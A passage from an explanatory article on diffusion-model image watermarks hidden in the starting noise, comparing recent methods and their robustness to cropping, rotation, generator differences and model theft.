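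A watermark that the public can check also cannot be undetectable, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone can use the public reader as a detector. An operator therefore has to choose between undetectability and public verification.

### Newer marks in the noise

Most of the recent methods are designed to recover more of the signs. Numbers close to zero change sign easily, so *T2SMark* (2025) puts its bits in numbers further from zero. *Gaussian Shannon* (2026) combines repetition with an error-correcting code. It expands 256 bits to 1,024 and repeats those 16 times, which again fills all 16,384 places. *ShapeMark* (2026) argues that such methods fail when an alteration changes the values of particular numbers, because each bit is tied to those values.

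Cropping and rotation are a particular problem because they move the picture relative to the positions where the verifier checks for each sign. *FARI* (2026) describes GaussMarker, which combines a Tree-Ring pattern with Gaussian Shading to compensate for this weakness. Once half of the recovered signs are wrong, they carry no more information than coin flips, and *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) treats the mark as gone at that point.

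The generator also affects robustness. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* converts each alteration into an equivalent amount of random noise in the recovered numbers. Even an unaltered picture has some of this noise because running the generator backwards is inexact, and the amount depends on the generator. A result for Stable Diffusion 2.1 may therefore not hold for a newer generator.

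None of these marks stays with a stolen model. The mark comes from the code that draws the starting noise, so a thief who has the weights can draw ordinary noise instead. The copying tests on latent diffusion models showed that a surrogate doesn't reliably learn the mark either. An undetectable mark is especially unlikely to carry over to a surrogate, because a detector could also learn any pattern that a surrogate could learn from the pictures.
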